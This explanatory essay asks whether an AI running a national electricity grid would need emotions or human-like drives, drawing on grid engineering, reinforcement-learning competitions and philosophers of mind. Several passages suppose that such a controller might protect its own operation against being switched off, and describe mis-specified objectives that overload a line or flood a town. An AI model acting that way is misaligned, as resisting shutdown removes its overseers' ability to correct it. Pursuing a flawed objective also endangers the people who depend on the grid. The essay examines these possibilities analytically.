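# Would an AI that runs a national electricity grid need emotions or human-like motives?

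## What running a national grid involves, and what the question asks

Whether an AI running a national electricity grid would need emotions or human-like motives is a test case in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The grid controller in this case is a hypothetical AI that issues the orders that keep a country's grid in balance. It would be a narrow AI, meaning one built and used for one kind of task, with actions and information limited to that task. The people who do this work today have feelings and motives, but whether the work requires them depends partly on what it involves.

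### What a transmission system operator does

A transmission system operator (TSO) is the company or public body that runs a country's high-voltage network. Spain has Red Eléctrica, France has RTE, Poland has PSE, and Great Britain has the National Energy System Operator (NESO). *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that these networks carry power at 100,000 volts or more to reduce losses over long distances, and that the operator's responsibility generally ends at the transformers that step the voltage down for local distribution. Staff in a control centre watch the system continuously. They must keep each line within its thermal limit, because an overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground. They must also hold voltage within a safe range and keep generation equal to load, the total power that customers draw.

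The balance has to hold at every moment because the wires themselves store almost nothing. Most large generators are heavy rotating machines that turn in step with one another, at a speed that corresponds to 50 hertz in Europe and 60 hertz in North America. When customers draw more power than the generators produce, the difference comes out of the energy of that rotation. The machines slow down and the frequency falls. Its initial rate of change is approximately

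df/dt = f₀ (G − L) / 2E

where f₀ is the normal frequency, G is generation, L is load and E is the kinetic energy in the rotating machines. Suppose a grid holds 150 gigawatt-seconds of such energy and a one-gigawatt power station fails. The frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1 / 300, or about 0.17 hertz per second. With no response it would lose a full hertz in about six seconds, which is less time than a person needs to read an alarm and telephone a power station.

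### The work by time scale

For that reason, the fastest work is already automatic. Protection relays open a circuit within a fraction of a second when current or voltage passes a set limit. Over the following seconds, generators, batteries and some large consumers provide frequency response by measuring the frequency on the spot and changing their output or demand without waiting for an order. The control room buys this response capability in advance. In Britain, NESO does so through auctions and tenders separate from the energy market, according to Woodhouse (2026) in *System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing*. If the response falls short, automatic load shedding disconnects some customers to keep the rest of the grid from collapsing. *Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*, a page updated in September 2026 by the US national laboratory NLR, describes many portions of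 the grid as responding to disruptions without immediate human intervention.

Dispatch works over minutes, through instructions to particular power stations, batteries and consumers to raise or lower their output or demand. In the British market, owners decide for themselves when their plants run, and NESO corrects the result through the Balancing Mechanism, which operates from a deadline called Gate Closure up to real time. Much of this correction is now needed because wind farms are concentrated in Scotland and the North Sea, while demand is concentrated in the south of England. When the lines between them are full, NESO pays generators in the north to stop and others further south to start. Software handles much of dispatch. NESO's May presentation, *Technology Stakeholder Focus Group* (2026), lists bulk dispatch, real-time predictions and national optimisation among the functions of its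 new balancing platform, alongside manual instructions. It also lists a reduced need for telephone instructions as one benefit of moving the electronic links to that platform, so NESO evidently still gives some instructions by telephone.

Operators can also relieve a crowded line by changing the network's topology, meaning which lines and substations connect to which. They can disconnect or reconnect a line remotely, or split a substation so that it behaves as two separate nodes. Either action costs almost nothing compared with paying power stations to change their output. But operators cannot steer power down a chosen path. When they disconnect a line, its flow spreads over the others and may overload one of them. There are a great many possible configurations, and the full optimisation problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Van der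 Sar and colleagues note that operators often rely on experience to resolve network problems in real time.

Scheduling determines, from a day to a few hours ahead, whether enough power plants will be running in the right places to meet demand. The registration document for NESO's *Volta* scheduling project describes a "heavily manual and iterative (47-step)" analysis that staff perform from the day before until four hours ahead.

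Outage planning stretches over weeks, months and sometimes years. Lines, transformers and power stations need maintenance, and planners must find dates when the grid can do without them and still keep running if it suddenly loses one more component. They have to consider the weather, crew availability, other outages and seasonal demand. Planning mistakes leave the control room with fewer options during the outage, but they don't become apparent until something fails.

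### How fast a grid can collapse

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal failed completely, and more than 50 million people lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found no single cause. It called the blackout the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind, because the cascade began with voltage that was too high. Most earlier collapses began with overloaded lines or a shortage of generation.

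Controlling voltage requires a second kind of balance. Besides the power that does useful work, alternating current carries reactive power, which moves back and forth between generators and equipment. A surplus of reactive power raises voltage. Some generators absorb it, and so do devices called shunt reactors, which operators connect when voltage is high. In Spain, many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to useful power, so when their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power. Once voltage passed a limit, protection equipment disconnected generators, so even less reactive power was absorbed and voltage rose further for the generators still connected. The timeline below combines the panel's account with POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the 472-page report.

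| Time on 28 April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points of the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts |
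| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to neighbouring countries open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

The collapse ended 84 seconds after voltage first rose and 27 seconds after the Granada transformer tripped. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff switched these reactors by hand, and deciding and switching took longer than the collapse. Operators had sensibly disconnected some reactors in the half hour before the blackout, when the system oscillated twice and voltage was low. They had also reduced exports and reconnected lines, which damped the oscillations and raised the voltage, so human control had worked on a scale of minutes.

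Software that supports human operators might not have closed the gap. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, says operators' automated analysis tools typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event triggers them, so the whole cascade could happen between two scheduled runs. Fast automation was not enough either. Load shedding ran as designed but failed because its designers had prepared it for falling frequency, and the problem was rising voltage.

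Accounts differ on where the weakness lay. Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that its reactors had worked correctly, and that such static devices cannot replace the continuous voltage control that certain generators were required to provide. EPRG (2026), the energy policy research group at Cambridge, pointed to conventional plants that responded less than required and faced no penalty for it, and added that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. These explanations are compatible with the panel's. None of them traces the failure to operators who cared too little, and even an acutely alarmed operator at 12:33:16 would have had only a manual switch and eight seconds to use it.

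The remedy under discussion is therefore more automatic control. According to POWER Magazine, the panel recommended that operators automate their shunt reactors. Enlit, a trade publication, reports a more cautious recommendation, that operators analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. Either way, a simple device would connect a reactor when voltage crosses a threshold.

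### Where AI stands in the control room

Grid operators use AI mostly for slower tasks, where people still have time to read its advice. Forecasting is the most established use. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that operators in the United States and elsewhere already use AI to predict swings in supply and demand, monitor lines and isolate faults. The Smith Institute, a British mathematics consultancy, built NESO a machine-learning model that recommends how much reserve capacity to hold. According to the institute's *National Energy System Operator* case study, experts set the acceptable level of risk, which they can vary with the situation, and the model calculates the reserve to match and must show engineers what contributed to the figure.

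NESO's larger effort is the Volta programme. One part is an AI adviser for the 47-step scheduling process, which has a budget of £1 million and runs from May 2025 to February 2026, according to the project page, NESO's *Volta*. Another is the Grand Optimiser, a design for linked dispatch models that NESO is developing with Tapestry, a project of Alphabet's innovation laboratory. NESO's *The Volta programme* lists the planned products as an architecture, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface. In *Volta programme*, the programme's manager, Ahmadi, showed a roadmap from the third quarter of 2025 on which the first prediction and scheduling tools would run alongside control room staff during 2026 without taking over from them. Her slides list "enhanced or automated operator decision support" as an aim, which leaves open how much a person will eventually do.

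Similar work is under way elsewhere. Poland's PSE has joined AI Grids, a three-year European project to build a model for forecasting, network planning and studies of flexibility. The first tests with operators are due at the end of 2026, according to XYZ's *Sztuczna inteligencja w energetyce. PSE dołączyły do europejskiej inicjatywy AI Grids*. In the United States, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing tools with Amazon Web Services, some of which use language models. One of its researchers says in AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* that the purpose is to augment human oversight. NLR is building AI agents that prepare and run grid studies, while human experts approve the decisions. Such tools are appealing because they can examine more scenarios than operators do. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said at a summit in July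 2026 that a grid has billions of plausible future scenarios and that operators analyse only a few, according to POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

Closed-loop use, in which a system's output goes straight to equipment with no person approving it, is rarer and more confined. The clearest recent case is on the customer's side of the meter. National Grid's announcement *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* (2026) describes software that adjusted a data centre's consumption in real time and cut the demand of a cluster of 96 Nvidia processors by more than a third in under a minute. The software controlled only one building's load, so a mistake would have had small effects. For actions with more serious consequences, such as autonomous protection, *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) suggests hybrid designs with fallback and manual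 modes.

The way operators interact is another reason for caution. In thousands of simulations of a working grid, RAND's researchers found that overall performance began to fall as more operators used AI, because those without it struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves. None of these projects gives a single AI authority over a national system. The grid controller would combine functions now split between relays, optimisation software and people, and would act on its own conclusions.

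### How engineers specify what a controller is to do

Engineers who build a controller have to state its task in a form that a machine can compute. An objective function is the formula whose value they build or train the system to make as large or as small as possible. For one hour of dispatch a simple version is

C = Σ cᵢpᵢ + K·u

where pᵢ is the energy ordered from power station i, cᵢ is that station's price, u is the demand left unserved, and K is a penalty for each unit of it. The software searches for the smallest C among the plans that match supply to demand and respect the limits of the lines. If gas power costs £90 per megawatt-hour and K is £6,000, the cheapest plan will start an available gas station before it disconnects anyone whom that station could supply. The priority of customers over fuel costs sits entirely in the number K, and a person chose it.

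Dispatch at noon affects what is possible at six, so each hour can't be planned separately. The standard model of choice over time is the Markov decision process (MDP), which van der Sar and colleagues set out for grid control. It has four parts. The state is a snapshot of the grid, such as the flow on every line and the output of every generator. The actions are the available orders, such as opening a particular line. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, which accounts for events such as a cloud bank arriving or a transformer failing. The reward is a numerical score for each step. A designer might give +1 for every five minutes in which all lines stay within their limits, and −1,000 for a blackout.

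In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by such rewards, the system adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximise the expected discounted return:

V(s) = E [ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

Here r is the reward for action a in state s at step t, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. The objective function of the whole process is the return, which adds up the rewards from all the steps.

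The planning horizon is how far ahead a controller counts consequences when it chooses an action. Designers can set a fixed limit, so that a scheduler that looks four hours ahead ignores anything later. They can also use γ to reduce the weight of consequences gradually with each step into the future. The weights 1, γ, γ², ... add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of the horizon in steps. RTE's open-source simulator for research competitions on grid control uses five-minute steps. With γ at 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps, or 50 minutes. At 0.99 it is 100 steps, or a little over eight hours, and an event at that distance still has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. A small increase in γ can therefore extend a controller's planning from the timescale of dispatch to that of scheduling.

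### Emotion, motive and the three questions

The psychological terms also need defining, because people use them almost interchangeably in everyday speech. An emotion is a state such as fear or anger that in humans combines an appraisal of the situation, a bodily change, a push towards action and usually a feeling. For example, when an operator sees the voltage climb, she judges it a threat, her pulse quickens, she reaches for the controls and she feels afraid. Affect is the felt pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. It includes moods as well as emotions, so it covers both the vague unease of a bad night shift and the relief when it ends.

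Motivation is whatever selects a system's actions and sets how strongly it pursues them. In a person this may be duty, ambition or fear of blame; in dispatch software it is the objective function and the procedure that minimises it. A goal is the outcome the system's choices steer towards, such as a frequency of 50 hertz. A drive is a standing push towards some kind of outcome, such as staying alive. It may be built in, as hunger is in animals, or derive from another goal. By these definitions any working controller has a motivation and a goal. The definitions don't establish whether it has emotion or affect, and whether it has a drive needs to be examined case by case.

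The question about the grid controller therefore holds three separate ones.

The question about affect is whether a system must have states that feel pleasant or unpleasant to it in order to balance a grid. Performance alone cannot answer this. Unless some necessary part of the work requires feeling, two controllers might issue identical orders for a year even though only one of them felt anything.

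*Does it need states that function like emotions?* Fear interrupts whatever a person is doing, narrows attention to the threat and speeds up some responses. A controller might need an internal signal that stops routine optimisation when a line fails and redirects computing power to containing the damage. Such a signal would be a functional emotion, an internal state that has some of the same effects as an emotion. The term doesn't imply that the system feels anything. Whether a controller needs such states is an engineering question, and the answer could depend on the kind of work.

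Part of the question is whether the controller must want things as people do. Human operators want to keep their jobs, have their colleagues' respect, get home and go on living. The formula for C includes none of these wants. A controller without them could still pursue its goal relentlessly, and might come to protect its own operation because it cannot balance the grid if someone switches it off. It could therefore lack human wants and still have drives, and a designer who had shown that it feels nothing would still have to find out which drives it had.

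## The argument that a single-task controller needs no emotion

The case that the grid controller could work without emotion starts from the way engineers specify a controller. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers can write the task of running a grid as an objective function with constraints.
2. Choosing actions that score well on that function takes only computation.
3. Human drives, such as those for survival and status, come from natural selection, which the controller did not undergo.
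4. Therefore the controller needs neither emotion nor human-like drives.

If computation is enough to do the task well, nothing else is necessary, so the claims about the task and about computation could support the conclusion by themselves. The claim about natural selection is a response to a separate suspicion, that a system intelligent enough to run a grid would have human motives even if the work didn't require them.

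### Pinker, Zador and LeCun, and Bostrom

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker describes beliefs as a kind of information, thinking as a kind of computation, and motivation as a kind of feedback and control. His later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) similarly describes a system as having a purpose when the gap between the present state and a goal state guides what it does. On this account, a controller needs only measurement, arithmetic and a connection to equipment to have a purpose, which supports the premise that computation is enough.

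Pinker then defines intelligence as the ability to use novel means to reach a goal, and holds that the goal itself comes from elsewhere. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. People confuse the two because they come together in humans. Natural selection is a competition, so the brains it produced combine reasoning with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. An AI need not copy that combination, any more than the inventors of the car had to copy the horse. Pinker is answering stories about robots that seize power, and his examples are mostly of conquest and domination. He doesn't discuss the fear or surprise that an operator might feel during a fault, so his essays bear more directly on human-like drives than on emotion.

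In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that natural selection built the goals of survival and reproduction into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. They say AI systems never went through that process and didn't need a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They note that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. They infer that the pursuit of dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. The example helps to separate intelligence from dominance but not from self-preservation, because every elephant, dominant or not, descends from animals that avoided death long enough to breed.

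The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception applies to a capable system with the goal of keeping a grid in balance.

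Bostrom argues that even a highly intelligent system would not necessarily come to care about what is worth caring about. He draws partly on David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but his thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if beliefs alone could motivate an agent, it might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, or it might plan superbly without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it. A grid controller could accurately predict that its human colleagues will resist a night shift, and use the prediction in its schedules, without caring about its own hours.

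Bostrom also contrasts an AI with an intelligent alien, which would have evolved and so might well care about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these at all. Here he agrees with Pinker and with Zador and LeCun. But the orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy, and he goes on to argue that such a system could have reason to protect itself as a means to many different goals. The thesis therefore allows for a highly capable controller with no human motives, but doesn't guarantee that a particular engineering project will produce one.

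### A governor and a dispatcher

Working controllers provide a more direct test of whether engineers can write the task down and whether computation can do the rest. One of the simplest is a governor, the device that adjusts how much steam or water enters a turbine. It measures the grid's frequency and changes the generating unit's output in proportion to the gap from the normal value:

ΔP = (P / R) × (f₀ − f) / f₀

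Here P is the unit's full output, f₀ is the normal frequency, f is the measured frequency, and R is the droop, the fractional fall in frequency that would take the unit from zero to full output. With a droop of 5% on a 50-hertz grid, that fall is 2.5 hertz. If the frequency drops by 0.1 hertz, which is 4% of 2.5 hertz, the governor of a 600 MW unit adds 4% of 600 MW, or 24 MW. If a one-gigawatt power station failed, forty such units with spare capacity could replace its output by adding about 25 MW each, and the frequency would settle slightly more than 0.1 hertz below normal.

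A governor's motivation, in the sense defined earlier, consists of the gap in frequency, which sets the direction of the response, and the droop, which sets its strength. If an engineer changed the droop to 2.5%, the same unit would add 48 MW. The engineer would only have changed a number, though an onlooker might say that the unit was trying harder. The governor also has a purpose in Pinker's sense, since a gap between a present state and a goal state guides the valve.

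A dispatch program has to compare alternatives as well. Suppose it must supply 800 MW for an hour from two plants. Plant A can produce up to 600 MW at £40 per megawatt-hour, and plant B up to 500 MW at £70. If A produces a megawatts, B produces the remaining 800 − a, and the hour costs

C = 40a + 70(800 − a) = 56,000 − 30a

Each megawatt generated by A instead of B saves £30, so the program raises a until it reaches a constraint, which here is A's maximum output of 600 MW. B supplies the other 200 MW, and the hour costs £38,000. If the line from A can carry only 500 MW, the program stops there, B supplies 300 MW, and the cost rises to £41,000.

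The £30 saving makes the program use A before B, as a preference might lead a person to do. Engineers call this saving the line's shadow price, the amount by which the cost would fall if the line could carry one more megawatt. A full line might frustrate a human dispatcher and lead her to ask for a bigger one. The program calculates the figure she would need to support that request.

The program handles a shortage with the same arithmetic. If damage reduced the line to 250 MW, the plants could deliver only 750 MW. The program would leave 50 MW of demand unserved, which at the earlier penalty of £6,000 per megawatt-hour would add £300,000 to the cost of the hour. Reluctance to disconnect people would not improve the plan, because the penalty already makes disconnection the last resort.

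Both controllers depend on someone specifying the task correctly. If an engineer forgot to enter the 500 MW limit, the dispatch program would order 600 MW from A, overload the line by 20% and record a saving of £3,000. A better optimiser would make the same mistake, because the limit would still be missing from the problem it solves.

Pinker considers a similar case, in which people tell an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam and it floods a town. He calls such scenarios self-refuting, partly because he thinks intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and understand what people mean. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that goals come from outside intelligence. A controller might work out that its designers would have wanted the line protected, yet have no goal that made it act on this. Engineers could give it the goal of following their intentions, but they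 would have to specify that goal too. Pinker's stronger reply is that engineers develop machines in stages and test them before relying on them. A trial run would quickly expose the overloaded line, but it might miss a limit that matters only in rare conditions.

### Learning to run a power network

People wrote the decision rules for the governor and the dispatcher, but a reinforcement learning agent learns its own through training, so it is a harder test of whether computation is enough. RTE, the French grid operator, started the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions in 2019 to find out whether learning agents could help control transmission grids. Competitors submit agents that run a grid in RTE's simulator in five-minute steps.

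The state an agent receives includes line flows, generator output, the grid's topology and the consumption at each point of demand. A line's loading, ρ, is especially useful. It is the line's flow divided by its thermal limit, so a line with ρ above 1 is overloaded. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) report in *Managing power grids through topology actions* that this state contains 1,429 numbers for a grid of about 36 substations.

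Agents can split or rejoin a substation, switch a line, change the output of generators and, where the grid has batteries, charge or discharge them. The choice is enormous because of the substations. Each usually has two busbars, the conductors to which its equipment connects. If a substation has n connections, of which m lead to generators, customers or batteries and the rest to lines, van der Sar and colleagues give the number of usable configurations as

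2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵐ − 1)

The power of two at the start counts the ways to divide the connections between the busbars, treating mirror images as the same. The bracket subtracts the cases in which a busbar has equipment but no line. If two of the connections are to a generator and a customer, a substation with six connections has 29 configurations, and one with 17 has 65,533. On the grid that Lehna and colleagues used, a single substation accounted for more than 97% of the 66,918 topology actions.

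The run ends if any generator or customer loses its connection. Lines that stay overloaded disconnect automatically, which can start a cascade. In some editions an opponent also disconnects lines without warning. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organisers' account of the 2020 edition, describes a robustness track with the opponent and an adaptability track with a growing share of renewable power.

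The reward used in training is a design choice. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) compared six rewards in *Learning to Run Power Networks*. One gives the agent 1 for every step on which the grid is still working and 0 when the grid fails or the agent attempts an illegal action. Another gives 2 − ρ, where ρ is the loading of the most heavily loaded line, which favours a wide safety margin. A more elaborate reward combines the cost of operation, the size of overloads, spare capacity and the distance from the grid's reference topology.

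The table follows the account of the winners by van der Sar and colleagues.

| Competition | Substations | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Two joint winners: a neural network trained on easier tasks first, and another trained partly by imitation |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | A network that chose a target topology |
| Summer 2020 | 36 and 118 | A network that proposed actions, with a simulator to choose among them |
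| 2021 | 36 | Expert rules, a network based on the summer 2020 winner, and emergency changes to generation |
| 2022 | 118 | Tree search over topology actions, with an optimiser for generation |
| 2023 | 118 | A trained network combined with a mathematical optimiser |

During training, the reward takes the place of wanting. After a batch of attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The trained network may no longer use the reward. It receives the grid's state and returns a probability for each action. Tree search still scores outcomes while it runs, by simulating many sequences of actions and favouring a first action from which the grid survives longest. Nearly all of these agents also have an activation threshold, usually a loading between 0.9 and 1, below which they leave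 the topology alone or return it to normal.

Learning is less important than this description suggests. Lehna and colleagues compared agents on 24 scenarios of the 2020 robustness track, each with 30 random seeds. On the competition's scale, an agent that does nothing scores 0, completing every scenario scores 80, and the remaining 20 points reward low costs. An older expert system scored 26.45. A rule-based agent that simulated a shortlist of actions and took the one with the lowest peak loading scored 38.44. The researchers then added actions that would keep the grid safe if a line failed, and a rule for returning to the normal topology, which raised the score to 48.90. The agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 49.12 with the same additions. The difference between the last two scores was far from statistically significant, although the learning agent decided faster. In the 2022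 competition, the agents in second and third place chose their topology actions without learning.

This result supports the premise about computation better than a clear win for reinforcement learning would have. Most of the improvement came from better candidate actions and more thorough checking. But neither method scored close to 80, and each completed only four of the 24 scenarios on every run.

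Later results on small grids are much higher. Zetto and colleagues tested agents on a grid with 14 substations, in runs of 8,064 steps, or 28 days. An agent that did nothing survived for 10.5% of the run on average. A strong learning agent with supporting rules survived for 91.8%, and tree search with the one-or-zero reward survived for 98.4%. These figures average the best point in each of four training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. Tree search with no learned guidance survived for about 90%, and the researchers suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and physics-based rules than in the learned policy.

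Zetto and colleagues' comparison of rewards also bears on whether engineers can write the task as an objective. With the elaborate reward, tree search lasted for only about 56% of the run. They think the reward's several terms created conflicting subgoals, such as efficiency at the expense of stability. The one-or-zero reward avoided the conflict by leaving out cost. A national operator has to consider cost, so the one-or-zero reward, though the simplest to learn from, doesn't fully describe the operator's task.

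*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) describes an agent trained to improve efficiency even when the grid is in no danger. The agent used no expert rules and consistently reduced power losses across 20 scenarios, but the grid had only five substations. Van der Sar and colleagues report that a 2025 method that learned by imitation outperformed the leading reinforcement-learning agents on a grid of 118 substations. Its training data labelled every candidate action with the line loadings that a simulator predicted, so the network learned how good each action was, not only which was best.

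### From a simulator to a national grid

Larger grids are still difficult. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tested an agent on simulated weeks of 2,017 steps. It kept a grid with 14 substations running for the whole week, one with 36 for an average of 1,774 steps, and one with 118 for 435 steps, or about a day and a half. On the 118-substation grid, a standard learning agent lasted 113 steps, and a version of the 2023 winner limited to topology actions lasted 718, or two and a half days.

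Size only partly explains the result. The largest grid also had an opponent that could disconnect three lines at once, and Dogoulis and Cordy's agent could make only one change per step, although the rules allowed several. Other tests have gone better. Van der Sar and colleagues cite a 2024 agent that survived an average of 1,436 steps on the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition. Still, real transmission networks have thousands of nodes, and no operator could accept a controller that lets the grid fail within a week.

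The simulator also does part of the operator's job. It handles voltage and the balance between generation and demand, so agents mainly have to prevent overloaded lines. During the 84 seconds of the Iberian blackout, an L2RPN agent would have had no control over voltage, which is what failed, and because it makes one decision every five minutes, it might not have acted at all. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes this research as steady-state control, meaning it deals only with flows after they have settled.

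Agents also never have to choose between a small, deliberate disconnection of customers and the risk of a larger one, because the run ends as soon as any customer loses power. The dispatch program could make that choice, but only if somebody had given it a penalty for disconnecting customers.

A defender of the argument could reply that a national controller would not have to learn everything. It could leave the first seconds after a disturbance to governors and relays, use an optimiser for dispatch and use a learned agent only for topology. Each of those parts can work without emotion, and the division resembles current practice. But parts that work properly on their own can still fail together, as the load shedding in the Iberian blackout showed. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2Grid-TR*, observe that earlier research concentrated on single agents even though grid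 control is often decentralised, and they offer a benchmark in which several agents share the work. *RL2Grid* (2025), another benchmark developed with transmission operators, describes more realistic simulators as necessary before deployment.

The first two premises are well supported for parts of the work, but these gaps leave them unproven for the whole. The gaps are not evidence that emotion is what is missing. Where one agent outlasted another, the known differences were in the actions the agents could consider, their rewards, their search methods and their supporting rules. A full national system might still need functional emotions, and the competitions were not designed to settle that.

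### Whether an unnecessary drive could still arise

A controller could have drives even if it doesn't need them. This hardly matters for a governor or a dispatch program, because an engineer can read every term and see that none concerns the machine's own survival. A trained network is harder to inspect. People choose its reward and training scenarios, but an algorithm sets its weights, and training reliably removes an unwanted tendency only if that tendency lowers the reward.

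The premise about natural selection is meant to close this gap, but it should be limited to the claim that the controller was not selected for its own survival and reproduction. The winner of the summer 2020 competition learned through evolution strategies, a method that makes random variations of a network, tests them and shifts the weights towards those that score well. This is a form of selection, so it isn't strictly true that no grid agent has undergone any. But the variants scored well by preventing overloads on a simulated grid, and none had to find food, escape a predator or outlive a rival.

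Stated this way, the premise rules out evolution as a source of human-like drives, but not other sources. Bostrom points out that a digital mind copied from a particular human brain might inherit that person's motives without having evolved itself. The premise also doesn't rule out a controller protecting itself in order to do its task. Zador and LeCun's conclusion that robots will remain under human command therefore goes further than their evidence, which concerns inherited instincts.

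Pinker leaves open the possibility that a machine could feel. He says that the computational theory of mind has never explained subjective experience, and mentions the suggestion that any sufficiently complicated feedback system might have it. He writes that he would take the idea seriously if a robot programmed to monitor itself and pose scientific questions asked, unprompted, why it had subjective experiences.

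## What emotions do in animals, and whether a controller must do the same work

Natural selection tends to remove traits that burden an animal without helping it, so the evolution of emotions suggests that they do something useful. Several researchers go further and argue that any capable agent, evolved or built, needs emotions or something very like them. If they are right, a grid controller would need them too.

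The argument for emotions starts with animals, which have several concerns and never enough time to think about all of them. Fear and surprise make an animal drop what it is doing when a predator appears. Liking and disgust let it judge options quickly, without working out every consequence. Anxiety makes it careful enough to keep away from dangers it has not yet met, and curiosity makes it investigate things whose use is not yet clear. A grid controller also has many concerns and little time, so by this reasoning it needs emotions too.

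The description of the work is hard to dispute. But the conclusion follows only if nothing except emotion can do that work.

### Emotion as an interrupt

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1967) described the human mind as a serial processor, one that does only a few things at a time. Such a processor pursues a main goal through smaller ones, as a person reaches an address by walking block by block. It can serve several goals by queuing them. It can also apply several criteria at once, as chess programs of the time did with the safety of their pieces and control of the centre. Simon wrote that none of this requires a special mechanism for emotion.

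A queue works only if everything in it can wait. To meet urgent needs in time, the processor also needs an interrupt system that keeps checking for trouble while the main work continues and can suspend that work. Hunger and thirst, for example, rise with the hours since the last meal or drink, and each interrupts other activity when it passes a threshold.

Simon identified this interrupt system with emotion. He was explaining human behaviour, not what computers can do. In his account, the interruption arouses the body, and the arousal then probably produces the feeling. He noted that animals still show normal emotional behaviour after extensive damage to the connections between the brain and the nerves that produce bodily arousal.

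In Simon's theory, emotion also fades with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, but an experienced one can keep talking because they have learned to handle the events that used to interrupt them as part of riding. By the same logic, a controller that had encountered most kinds of fault in simulation would need fewer interruptions.

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, extended the idea to machines. They traced emotions to interactions between motives, as when the violation of one motive disturbs processes that other motives have started. Sloman, a philosopher, summarised the argument in *Emotions* (1990), a message to an internet discussion group. He argued that intelligent agents with limited resources and many changing motives, in a largely unpredictable world, need mechanisms that can "incidentally" generate emotional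 states. Simon considered emotion itself useful, whereas Sloman considered the mechanisms useful and emotional states a possible side effect. If Sloman is right, a controller might have emotional states without needing them.

In the "Emotion" section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky doubted that machines could be intelligent without any emotions. He argued that any goal that lasts long enough conflicts with others, so a long project needs some defence against competing goals. In his example, the part of a tired person's mind devoted to work triggers a fantasy about a Professor Challenger, and the anger this arouses keeps the person awake.

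A grid controller has conflicting aims too, such as low cost and secure supply, but its designers can settle that conflict in advance by setting the penalty K for unserved demand. The controller also does not get sleepy. Minsky predicted that machines able to alter their own abilities would need complex checks and balances. That prediction does not cover a controller that cannot rewrite itself.

In a psychology opinion article, Inzlicht and his co-authors (2015) argued that cognitive control, the ability to override a habit to reach a goal, depends on negative affect. A standard test of this ability asks people to name the colour in which a word is printed, which is harder when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. If the argument is correct, the unpleasantness of such a conflict is part of how people exert control. A controller could detect a conflict by comparing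 numbers, such as the orders that two of its subroutines propose for the same power station. The article's evidence is about how humans exert control, so it can't establish that there is no other way.

### Quick valuation and the gambling task

After dealing with an interruption, an agent still has to choose among its options. *Genes, affect, and reason* (Moss, 2016) describes a common belief that autonomous robots need something like affect to narrow the choice, because purely intellectual assessment would have too many possibilities to consider. This problem is acute in grid control, where a grid of only 36 substations had 66,918 topology actions.

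The best-known evidence that emotion narrows choices in people comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. His somatic marker hypothesis, set out in *Descartes' Error* (1994), is that the brain associates a choice with the bodily state that followed it, such as a tightening of the stomach after a loss. When a similar choice comes up, the brain reproduces that state, or a representation of it, which marks the option as bad before any detailed reasoning. Damasio thought these associations depended on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes.

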